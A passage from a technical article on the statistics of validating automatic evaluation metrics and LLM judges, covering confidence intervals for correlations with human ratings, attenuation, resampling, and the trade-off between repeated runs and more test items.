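The formula also applies when the same items get new human ratings and the metric's scores stay fixed. If the labels have a reliability of 0.8, r moves by 0.025, more than it does between runs of the metric. This assumes that the raters' errors are independent between items.

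### The interval over items

For other items of the same kind, the usual 95% interval uses the Fisher transformation:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh} r \pm 1.96\,\frac{c}{\sqrt{n-b}}\right)$$

Here n is the number of points in the correlation, and the constants b and c come from Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*. For Pearson, c = 1 and b = 3; for Spearman, c = √(1 + r²/2) and b = 3; for Kendall, c = √0.437 and b = 4. The table uses the Pearson constants with r = 0.6, a metric reliability of 0.9 and a label reliability of 0.8.

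| Items (N) | Standard deviation of r between runs | Standard deviation of r with new human ratings | 95% interval over items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.046 | 0.063 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.56 to 0.64 |

With the three summaries of the invented example, the formula divides by zero, so the interval covers everything from −1 to 1.

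The interval already includes run noise, because the score of every new item would have its own noise. Adding the variation between runs would count that noise twice. With 200 items, run noise accounts for only about 15% of the variance behind the interval, so removing it would narrow the interval only slightly. Averaging the correlations from five runs gives an estimate about as precise as a single run with 28 more labelled items.

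The contrast is larger for correlations over systems, because each point is an average over many texts and contains little noise. Suppose noise makes up 2% of the variance between 17 systems' averages, and the correlation with human judgments is 0.65. The correlation would move by only about 0.026 between runs, but its 95% confidence interval would be 0.25 to 0.86.

A metric with no run noise can have an even wider interval. ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with reference summaries, so repeated runs give the same score. Deutsch and colleagues found that the interval for its system-level Kendall correlation with human judgments was 0.49 to 0.74 on a dataset with 58 systems and −0.09 to 0.84 on one with 16. At the lower end of the second interval, ROUGE-2 would put more than half of all pairs of systems in the wrong order.

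Language models used as judges show the same pattern. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small judges that gave nearly identical scores when the test was repeated. Their correlations with human ratings had 95% intervals of 0.15 to 0.41 and 0.18 to 0.49.

### Noise lowers the correlation

Random error also pulls the correlation towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation. Independent noise leaves the covariance between metric and labels unchanged on average but increases the variance of both, and the correlation divides by both standard deviations. Hence

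$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{metric}}\times\text{reliability}_{\text{human}}}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the long-run scores of the metric and those of the raters.

Suppose the true correlation is 0.9, and the reliabilities are 0.7 for one run of the metric and 0.8 for the human labels. The observed correlation for one run would then be 0.9 × √(0.7 × 0.8) = 0.67. Averaging each item's scores over five runs raises the metric's reliability to 0.92 (by the Spearman–Brown formula) and the correlation to 0.77. With unlimited runs, the correlation would approach 0.80. Reaching 0.9 would also require error-free human labels.

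Averaging the correlations from five runs gives a different result from averaging the scores first and then correlating them with the human labels. In this example, the correlations average 0.67, while the averaged scores correlate at 0.77. With 200 items, the five single-run correlations would typically lie between about 0.64 and 0.70, all below 0.77. In the invented example, the two runs' Pearson correlations average 0.44, but the summaries' mean scores correlate with the human labels at 0.50.

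The lower correlation applies when people run the metric once, and the higher one applies when they average five runs. An author who validates the average but publishes single-run scores overstates how well those scores track human judgment.

In *Benchmarking Contextual and Paralinguistic Reasoning in Speech-LLMs* (2025), a Llama judge scored each answer five times, and its mean scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the average ratings of three people. The paper concludes that the evaluation is stable and well suited to large-scale benchmarking. The small standard deviations between runs support the claim of stability, but the correlation was calculated from only 27 questions. If it is a Pearson correlation, its 95% confidence interval is 0.45 to 0.86.

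### Noise in the human labels

Human labels are often much noisier than the metric. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a single rater's reliability ranged from 0.49 to 0.55, depending on the criterion. At a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect metric would be expected to correlate with one rater at only √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Averaging the ratings of three such raters raises that to 0.87.

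The ceiling can be much lower. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared judge models with workers who rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. They estimated the reliability of the workers' average ratings per occupation at 0.093, which puts the ceiling near 0.30. A judge that correlates with these averages at 0.25 may therefore be nearly perfect or fairly poor, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

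Noise in human labels has less effect on averages over many texts. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, studied pairs of systems from SummEval, for which experts rated 100 summaries per system. They estimate that a predictor that always picked the truly better system would still disagree with the human labels on about 5% of pairs. ROUGE disagreed on about 30%. Almost all of ROUGE's disagreement came from systematic errors in the metric, which neither more ratings nor repeated runs would remove.

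Attenuation also complicates the common practice of comparing judge–human agreement with agreement among people. Suppose raters have a single-rating reliability of 0.5, and a judge with a reliability of 0.9 has long-run scores that correlate at 0.8 with the raters' long-run average. Two people then correlate with each other at 0.50, the judge with one person at 0.54, and the judge with the average of three people at 0.66. The judge seems to agree with people more than they agree with each other, although its long-run scores still differ from theirs. Part of its lead comes from comparing the judge with an average while comparing people one to one. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) uses separate symbols for the judge's correlation with single raters and with their mean.

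Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, found this pattern on MNLI, where five people labelled whether one sentence follows from another. They drew 20 labels per item from Claude 3 Sonnet (2024). The model's majority label and the human majority had an alpha of 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among individual people. But on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model's alpha with them was 0.83. The people's own alpha there was 1.00 because the items were chosen for unanimous labels, so the gap exaggerates the difference. Still, the model clearly made errors on these items. Its own labels agreed with each other at 0.96, so drawing more of them would not have corrected many of those errors.

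One can correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the earlier example, 0.67/√0.56 recovers the 0.9. The result is sensitive to the reliability estimates. If the evaluator had estimated them at 0.6 and 0.5 instead of 0.7 and 0.8, the corrected correlation would be 1.22, which is impossible because correlations cannot exceed 1. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder case with questionnaire data, in which underestimated reliabilities for short subscales inflated the corrected human correlations. It is therefore best to report the corrected value alongside the uncorrected one and both reliabilities.

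The correction also can't remove errors that a judge repeats in every run, which can make up most of its error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that ten ratings by the same judge were equivalent to only between one and two independent ratings. For the judge with the most strongly correlated errors, going from ten to twenty ratings raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

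### Twenty samples against one

If averaging raises reliability, correlations with human labels should vary less between runs when each score is an average of many samples. Fujisaki, Takagi and colleagues (2024) expected this in *A Dataset for Evaluating LLM-based Evaluation Functions for Research Question Extraction Task*, but their result seems to contradict it.

The researchers had GPT-4 extract three candidate research questions from each of 104 papers on language processing. Three people scored how well each candidate captured the paper's problem and method and whether it had the right form. Agreement was poor, so the researchers kept only the 217 of 312 candidates on which at least two annotators agreed. They then tested published scoring methods with GPT-4o (May 2024) as the judge. To study repeatability, they ran two of the methods three times each at temperature 1, one that takes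 a single sample per item and one that averages 20. The 20-sample method's Spearman correlations sometimes varied more across runs than the single-sample method's, and the researchers suggest that multiple sampling may not make results much more reliable.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the two methods differ in more than the number of samples. The 20-sample method, by Chiang and Lee, also makes the judge explain its grade. How much r moves depends on the reliability of the averaged scores. Averaging 20 samples raises a single-sample reliability of 0.2 to only 0.83, so r still moves less for a different method whose reliability is 0.9 with one sample.

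Three trials are also too few to tell which method varies less. With normally distributed results, one standard deviation would have to be about 6.2 times the other for the difference between them to be significant at the 5% level. Even if the 20-sample method's correlation truly varied half as much, it would appear to vary more in one out of five such experiments. A fair test would compare the same method with 1 and with 20 samples, over many runs of each.

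The study's correlations are less certain than their stability across runs suggests. The highest, for how well a question captured the paper's method, was 0.49, with a Fisher interval of 0.38 to 0.59. For how well a question captured the problem, the same scoring method had a correlation of 0.12, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.25. These intervals assume that the 217 questions are independent, but up to three come from each paper, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

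### Resampling items and raters

The bootstrap can handle such groups, and it doesn't require normally distributed scores. To bootstrap a correlation over items, an evaluator:

1. draws N items at random from the original N, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all;
2. keeps each drawn item's metric score and human label together, and computes r;
3. repeats this several thousand times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

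If items come in groups, the evaluator draws whole groups. For Fujisaki and colleagues' data, that would mean drawing papers. Lyu and Thompson drew tasks, since each task had about five answers, and the study of audio judges drew whole conversations.

Resampling items also accounts for rating errors that are independent between items, because each drawn item comes with its own errors. It doesn't account for individual raters' habits if the same few people rate everything. To support a claim about other raters, the evaluator has to resample raters as well, keeping each rater's ratings together. With three raters this is very crude, because one draw in nine consists of the same person three times. The labels in such draws are also noisier than the average of all three raters' labels, which lowers the resampled correlations.

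A recent example is Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, although their metric scores videos and not language. It measures how convincingly software has removed an object from a video. Twenty people ranked the results of four removal programs for each video. From 10,000 bootstrap resamples, Li and colleagues obtained these intervals for the Kendall correlation between the metric and the human rankings:

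| Set | Videos | Kendall correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVE-M | 80 | 0.699 | 0.621 to 0.772 |
| PROVE-H | 100 | 0.763 | 0.706 to 0.817 |

They describe this as resampling "the human-ranking data", which could mean resampling videos, raters or both. The widths look plausible for resampling videos, since they would imply that correlations for single videos have a standard deviation of about 0.3. Resampling raters would probably matter less. The reported agreement among raters corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.65 between two people, so the average ranking of 20 people would have a reliability of about 0.97. Neither kind of resampling shows how the metric would perform on other removal programs, so a reader who uses it on a fifth program has to assume that program resembles the four in the study.

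Deutsch and colleagues examined this choice for summaries, where the scores form a grid of systems and source documents. An evaluator can resample the systems, the documents or both. Resampling only the documents gives an interval for these particular systems on new documents, and resampling both extends it to new systems. To compare the options, they split the systems and documents of three datasets in half 1,000 times, computed a 95% interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. The figures below are for correlations over systems.

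| Method | Share of held-out correlations inside the interval, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Fisher transformation | 72%, 87%, 85% |
| Resampling systems | 76%, 81%, 80% |
| Resampling documents | 58%, 70%, 68% |
| Resampling both | 82%, 98%, 94% |

They recommend resampling both systems and documents because its results are closest to 95%. But a correct 95% interval for the true correlation should contain the second half's correlation only about 83% of the time, because that correlation has sampling error of its own. By that standard, resampling only systems and the Fisher transformation do reasonably well, and resampling both gives somewhat cautious intervals. Resampling only documents gives intervals that are too narrow by either standard, so most of the uncertainty comes from having few systems.

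A bootstrap interval holds only if new items resemble the old ones. Two of the three datasets contain summaries of the same collection of news articles. One has summaries chosen at random, and the other has summaries chosen to cover a range of metric scores. The correlations in the second were generally higher and their intervals narrower. Deutsch and colleagues think the second set was easier to score because it mixed good and bad summaries. An evaluator who chooses clearly good and clearly bad texts can therefore get a high, precise correlation that won't hold for ordinary outputs.

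### Comparing two metrics on the same items

Correlations from different papers are a poor basis for choosing a metric. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) found in their review, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, that researchers validate metrics on different tasks and datasets, with different correlation measures and human judgments of varying quality. A fair comparison of two metrics needs the same items and the same human labels for both.

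Requiring that two correlations' confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test of whether the correlations differ. Both are computed from the same items and the same human labels, including any labelling errors, so much of their uncertainty cancels in the difference. Suppose two metrics correlate with human labels at 0.60 and 0.52 over 200 items. Their 95% intervals, 0.50 to 0.68 and 0.41 to 0.61, overlap widely. If the metrics correlate with each other at 0.8, the difference is still significant under Williams' test, which accounts for that correlation (t = 2.2). If they correlate at only 0.3, less of the uncertainty cancels and the difference is not significant (t = 1.3).

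A paired bootstrap also tests the difference between two correlations, but without assuming normality. The evaluator draws items as before, computes both correlations on each draw, and takes the percentiles of their difference. If the interval excludes zero, the data favour one metric. Lyu and Thompson used this method to compare judges on the same responses. For a fine-tuned judge, a new protocol that added examples and scored several answers together raised the correlation with workers' ratings by 0.033, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.062. Separate intervals for the two correlations would probably have overlapped, because each would extend nearly 0.03 in both directions even if all 4,646 ratings were independent.

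Deutsch and colleagues prefer a permutation test. It puts the two metrics on the same scale, swaps their scores at random for about half of the summaries, and recomputes the difference between the correlations. The test repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference was larger than the one originally observed. To see how often each test detects a real difference, they compared ROUGE-1 with a version calculated from only a random part of each summary. The permutation test detected the difference most often, and Williams' test almost never did. They attribute this to the modest correlations in summarisation, and expect Williams' test to do better in machine translation, where correlations are often near 0.9.

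That experiment did not measure how often the tests report a difference that isn't there, which is a particular concern for correlations over systems. When each system has 100 summaries, swapping the two metrics' scores on a random half of them gives both metrics nearly the same system averages. The shuffled differences in correlation are therefore small, and an ordinary difference can look significant. For a claim about new systems, a paired bootstrap that also resamples systems is safer, although it will miss more real differences.

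If the metrics use random samples, each must be tested with the number of runs it will have in use. The metric in the attenuation example has a correlation of 0.67 with human labels when run once and 0.77 when averaged over five runs. Comparing its five-run average with a single run of another metric could therefore favour it even if the two were equally good.

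## Can a stable metric still measure the wrong thing?

A judge that gives every text a 4 has a run-to-run standard deviation and CV of zero, but its correlation with human labels is undefined because its scores never vary. Someone comparing metrics only by stability would rank it first.

The example separates reliability from validity. To see the difference, we can split an item's long-run score into three parts:

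$$\mu_i = q_i + b + d_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the item's value for the quality the metric is supposed to measure, $b$ is an offset shared by all items, and $d_i$ is a lasting error specific to item i. Reliability concerns only the run noise around $\mu_i$, so a metric can be perfectly reliable even when $b$ and $d_i$ are large. Validity depends on these lasting errors and on what someone takes the score to mean. For example, the same word counts are a valid measure of length but a poor measure of coherence.

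### Consistent judges that disagree with people

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari compared two small language models from 2024, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as judges with nine human raters. Every rater and model scored 300 responses to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the models did this three times with the same instructions. LLaMA gave 97.3% of the responses the same score all three times, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their Pearson correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, and they overscored by an average of 23.0 and 9.5 points.

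Nearly all the disagreement between the judges and the human raters must come from errors that persist across runs. The judges' scores hardly varied, and the mean of the nine human raters contains almost no noise, because any two raters correlated at 0.967 on average. The judges also seem to share some of these errors. They correlated with each other at 0.53, but if the quality that people rated were the only thing connecting them, we would expect about 0.09, the product of their correlations with the human ratings (0.275 × 0.340). Agreement between the judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

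The study used only two judges, both small and old, and all the responses came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The correlations also varied by subject. LLaMA's was 0.59 for factual questions and 0.03 for mathematics, with 60 responses in each group. The study shows that a judge can be consistent without agreeing with people, but its results are weak evidence about current judges.

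Norman and colleagues found the same combination in some newer models. They tested 21 judges, including several from early 2026, on pairs of answers shown in both orders. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B (2025) had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but it favoured one of the two positions in about 69% of its verdicts. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, its agreement with the labels was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Not all the judges had this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reached 0.88 on the same scale and had almost no position bias.

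### A constant offset

Even a high correlation can hide a large error, because it ignores a constant offset. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 judges graded 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average grades spanned 219 points. Five of the judges illustrate the pattern:

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Pearson correlation |
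|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | +30 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | −55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | −189 | 0.53 |

Each essay had only one human score, so we can't be sure where zero belongs in the middle column, but this doesn't affect the gaps between the judges.

A constant offset in a judge's scores cancels out if the evaluator only compares systems graded by that judge, but it matters when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays had a passing human score but a failing score from one severe judge, Amazon's Nova Lite.

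The usual remedy is to have the judge grade some essays that people have already scored, then subtract the average difference from its scores. With 100 such essays, the share of all essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed dropped to 10%, but it now wrongly passed another 16%. The typical (root-mean-square) error across the judges fell only from 191 points to 160, so most of the error was not a constant offset. On two of four sets of English essays, the judges also graded better essays more harshly, which subtracting a single number can't correct.

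### A shared cause

A metric can also correlate with human labels because both depend on a third factor. Suppose a metric's scores correlate with response length at 0.8 and human ratings correlate with length at 0.6. The metric will then correlate with the ratings at 0.48 even if length is their only connection, and this correlation will be as stable as any other.

The partial correlation removes the linear effect of a suspected cause. With x for the metric, y for the human ratings and z for length,

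$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

In the example, the numerator is 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. When Tiwari applied this check, the correlations barely changed, from 0.275 to 0.265 for LLaMA and from 0.340 to 0.364 for Qwen. Length therefore didn't explain those judges' limited agreement with people.

On widely used benchmarks, surface features can predict human labels quite well. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors that used only features such as length, punctuation and formatting. They matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, where guessing would match 50%. Norman and colleagues tested judges that matched between 79% and 85% of the human votes on MT-Bench, excluding ties. These judges did about 30 points better than guessing but only 11 to 18 points better than the surface features.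 The two studies may not have used exactly the same pairs.

Controlling for answer length doesn't always remove length bias. RewardBench, another set of answer pairs, keeps the preferred answers from being longer than the rejected ones. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is correct for 59.7% of the pairs.

None of this proves that judges rely on length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, although they used only one prompt. A longer answer may also be better because it is more complete, in which case controlling for length removes some of the quality the metric should measure. A simpler safeguard is to report how well a length-only metric does on the same labels.

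### The wrong quality

A score may track a real quality that isn't the one in its name. Xiao and colleagues checked for this by correlating each of G-Eval's four scores for summaries with all four kinds of expert rating. If the names are right, each score should correlate best with the expert rating of the same name. These are the Kendall correlations across 17 summarisation systems, with GPT-4 (2023) as the judge:

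| G-Eval score | Expert coherence | Expert consistency | Expert fluency | Expert relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Consistency | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Fluency | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The consistency and relevance scores each correlate best with the expert ratings of the same quality, but the coherence score correlates better with expert fluency and relevance than with expert coherence. Its 0.65 correlation with expert coherence would look like decent evidence for a coherence metric if it were reported alone.

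With 17 systems, however, the difference between 0.65 and 0.75 is well within sampling error. The Fisher intervals are about 0.39 to 0.81 and 0.55 to 0.87. G-Eval's coherence and relevance scores correlated with each other at 0.90, higher than any figure in the table, which is stronger evidence that it blurs the two. The experts also had trouble separating them. Coherence and relevance correlated at 0.86 in a statistical model of their ratings, so the blurring may come partly from the human reference.

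Newer judges seem to separate the qualities better. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared how closely the scores for different criteria agreed, and found that two judges kept the four criteria about as distinct as experts did but grouped them differently. Gemma 3 gave similar scores for coherence and fluency (alpha 0.53), while the experts did not (−0.17). Alpha is also lower when one criterion gets higher scores overall than the other, so the experts' low figure may partly reflect their habit of giving nearly every summary top marks for fluency.

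### When people disagree with one another

All these comparisons assume that human labels are a sound reference, which is doubtful where people disagree. Elangovan and colleagues divided the MNLI sentence pairs by how much the five human labels for each pair agreed. On the 16% of pairs with the least agreement, alpha was only 0.04 among people, but 0.37 between the judge's majority label and the human majority label. A judge can therefore appear to match people best, relative to how well they match each other, on the items where the right answer is least clear.

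Much of this is an artefact of choosing items that people disagreed on. If two people gave different answers to every yes/no question in a set, their agreement with each other is 0%, but a coin flip agrees with each of them half the time. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that when many items are uncertain, random labels can seem to match people better than people match each other.

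In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) have since reanalysed three sets of human ratings from software engineering to test how much of the apparent advantage remains under a fairer comparison. Studies usually compare a judge with the median of several people's ratings, so they compared each rater with the median of the others. On this basis, the best judge from each original study scored below the human baseline overall.

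They also replaced the judge with a person, whose ratings they excluded when selecting the contested items. For code summaries, this person showed the same apparent advantage in judging content as GPT-4-turbo had. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the original judges.

Disagreement among human annotators can also make a judge look worse than it is. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did (alpha 0.41 against 0.09), but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges follow a pattern shared among models, not human judgment. That may be true, but if a single annotator's reliability is 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge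 would correlate with that average at only about 0.48.

For some items, several ratings may be equally defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that the usual validation methods can then select the wrong judge. That judge performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

### What a failed stability check rules out

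Stability checks are still useful because an unreliable score can't be a valid measure of single items. By the attenuation formula, a score's correlation with anything else can't be expected to exceed the square root of its reliability. If an evaluator needs item scores that correlate with human judgment at 0.8, they can rule out any metric with a reliability below 0.64 before collecting human labels. This check uses the reliability of the item scores, not the CV of the run score.

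A failed stability check also applies only to the number of samples tested, and the metric may pass with more. Suppose metric A has a reliability of 0.5 and its long-run scores correlate with human judgment at 0.9, while metric B has a reliability of 0.99 but a long-run correlation of 0.6. If the human labels are error-free, one run of A correlates with them at 0.64 and an average of five runs at 0.82. B stays at 0.60 however many runs are averaged, so an evaluator who chose B for its stability would get the metric that correlates less with human judgment.

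### Tests that bear on validity

An evaluator can edit texts to see whether the score changes when it should. Chen and colleagues did this for judges that assess whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed the meaning, for example by removing the word "may" or extending a result to a new field. Others changed only the format, word order or style. Three people decided which edits actually changed the claim.

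The researchers set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after the harmless edits. The seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), changed its verdict on 56% of the edits that mattered. Most of the seven were small or low-cost models, and some may have detected a change without moving their grade past the cut-off. The test can identify the metric that always answers 4, which would score 100% on the harmless edits and 0% on the others.

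Another approach tests whether an LLM judge could replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator in turn. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people label different items. For each item, it replaces one of several human labels with the model's and measures how much disagreement within the group rises. By default, the model passes if the data show that the increase is less than 10%.

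Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 35% of the combinations passed, or 47% when each judge used the best of five prompting methods. The higher figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the best method was chosen after the results were known. The test also can't detect errors that the model shares with people. If both overrate long answers, replacing a person with the model won't lower the agreement.

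Finding shared errors requires items whose correct scores don't depend on anyone's opinion. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short science answers from known pieces, so the right verdict on every line of a ten-line checklist was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. Internal consistency, a standard measure of how well the checklist lines agree with one another, was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it did not detect these errors.

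Checked against the correct answers, the judge had accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so the evaluator could start by rewriting those five.

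## What uncertainty do repeated runs leave out, and how many are worth paying for?

Repeated runs show how much a score varies with random sampling. They use the same items, prompt and judge model each time, so they don't reveal any error from choosing those particular ones. For many benchmark scores, the choice of items adds more uncertainty than the sampling does, and more runs won't reduce it.

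### Two sources of variance

Suppose two models each score about 50% on 100 questions. Model A always answers the same 50 correctly and fails the rest, so it scores exactly 50% in every run. Model B has an even chance on every question, so its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. Model A's score would also vary by about 5 points if the evaluator drew different sets of 100 similar questions, because some sets would contain more questions that it can answer than others. One run therefore leaves the same uncertainty about both models' ability. Averaging enough runs removes that uncertainty for model B but doesn't reduce it for model A.

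Wang describes this with the law of total variance. Take one item at random and score it once. The variance of that score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_{ir})=\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_e^2$$

where $\sigma_\mu^2$ is the variance of the long-run scores between items and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the run noise in one item's score, averaged over items. For a score averaged over N randomly chosen items and R runs, this becomes

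$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_\mu^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{R}\right)$$

More items shrink both terms, but more runs shrink only the noise.

The spread of scores within each item gives $\sigma_e^2$. The variance of the items' average scores overstates $\sigma_\mu^2$ because each average over R runs still contains noise with variance $\sigma_e^2/R$, which the evaluator has to subtract. One of Wang's tests compared two models on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, with five answers per question. Without a correction of this kind, the estimated item variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

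### When the items are the target

Sometimes the evaluator cares only about the items in the test set. Wang's examples are a driving-theory test whose questions are all public and a list of important open problems. The same is true of a company that checks an updated model against 300 standard customer requests. In these cases, differences between items add no uncertainty, and the variance of the score is just $\sigma_e^2/(NR)$.

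Wang argues that most evaluations are about an underlying ability, so the uncertainty should include the variance between items. Whether it should depends on the claim. Run noise is enough for "this model solves 60% of these 99 problems", but "this model solves 60% of recent problems like these" requires the variance between items as well. A plain "± 1.0 over five runs" supports the narrower claim, and readers will often mistake it for support for the broader one.

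### How much repetition can buy

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both terms for 16 models, from GPT-4.1 (2025) to Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026). Each model attempted each of 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode five times under each of two prompts, at temperature 0.3 where the provider allowed it. They checked the programs with LeetCode's own tests, not a judge model.

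With 99 problems and five runs, it is tempting to treat the 495 results as independent attempts. This amounts to using the variance $(\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_e^2)/(NR)$, which is wrong for either claim. For new problems, it divides the item variance by 495 when there are only 99 different problems. For the fixed set, it includes an item variance that should not be there at all. These are the results for GPT-4.1, which passed 59.6% of its attempts:

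| Claim | Variance | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New problems of this kind | $(\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_e^2/R)/N$ | 18.2 points |
| These 99 problems | $\sigma_e^2/(NR)$ | 4.1 points |
| Neither (all runs pooled) | $(\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_e^2)/(NR)$ | 8.6 points |

For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. These medians cover 14 models and exclude two that had inconsistent settings. In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled 95% interval contained the true score for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

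To see how far repetition can help with new problems, compare the variance after one run with the variance after infinitely many. The ratio is

$$1+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_\mu^2}$$

The median ratio of the variance with one run to the variance with unlimited runs was 1.34. Because an interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%, and five runs would narrow it by about 11%. Across models, the reduction from unlimited runs would range from 2% for Qwen-Turbo to 23% for Gemini 3 Flash.

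The gain is small because, on average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Repetition would help more on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty, or at a higher temperature. Zhou and colleagues also took the newest problems instead of sampling at random from a larger pool, so treating them as a sample of "new problems of this kind" is somewhat idealised. The gain was also small under the second prompt, where the median ratio was 1.29.

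### Choosing the number of runs

If suitable problems are free and only the model's answers cost money, one run over as many problems as possible gives the most precise estimate of the model's score on new problems. With GPT-4.1's variances, one answer to each of 500 problems gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points, while five answers to each of 100 problems give 4.5.

Good problems are rarely free, though. Someone has to write them, check them and keep them out of training data. Let each problem cost $c_p$ and each generated answer $c_g$, so that the whole evaluation costs $N(c_p+Rc_g)$. For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues find that the variance is lowest at

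$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_\mu^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

For GPT-4.1, $\sigma_e^2$ is 0.0545 and $\sigma_\mu^2$ is 0.1883, a ratio of 0.29. Suppose a problem costs $10 and an answer 10 cents. Then R* = √(0.29 × 100) = 5.4, so the evaluator should make about five runs. A budget of $1,050 could buy any of these designs:

| Runs | Problems | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
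| 1 | 103 | 4.9 points |
| 2 | 102 | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 100 | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 87 | 4.7 points |

The exact number of runs hardly matters, since two are nearly as good as five and even 20 do little harm. If the problem cost only $1, the optimum, R*, would fall to 1.7.

A better reason to make a second run is that $\sigma_e^2$ cannot be estimated from one. Without that estimate, the evaluator can't give an interval for the fixed set or tell whether more runs would be worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs, though its results will be rough. When they estimated the variance ratio from such a pilot on half of the problems and checked it on the other half, the estimate was off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average, which is large given that the ratio typically exceeds 1 by 0.34. The pilot can still distinguish a benchmark where repetition might halve the interval from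 one where it can't.

The calculation is different if the target is a fixed benchmark too large to run in full. Leaving items out adds uncertainty, while ordinary run noise depends only on the total number of answers, as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) notes. For a plain average, it is therefore best to cover every item once before repeating any. With GPT-4.1's variances and a benchmark of 1,000 problems, one answer to each of 500 problems gives a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 4.2 for five answers to each of 100.

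Repeats can also be worth running because they show that there is little noise. The method in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats, and uses the disagreement between repeats to set an upper limit on the error. If the repeats agree, the interval gets narrower. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 answers per configuration, its intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

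### Why averaging helps more when comparing two models

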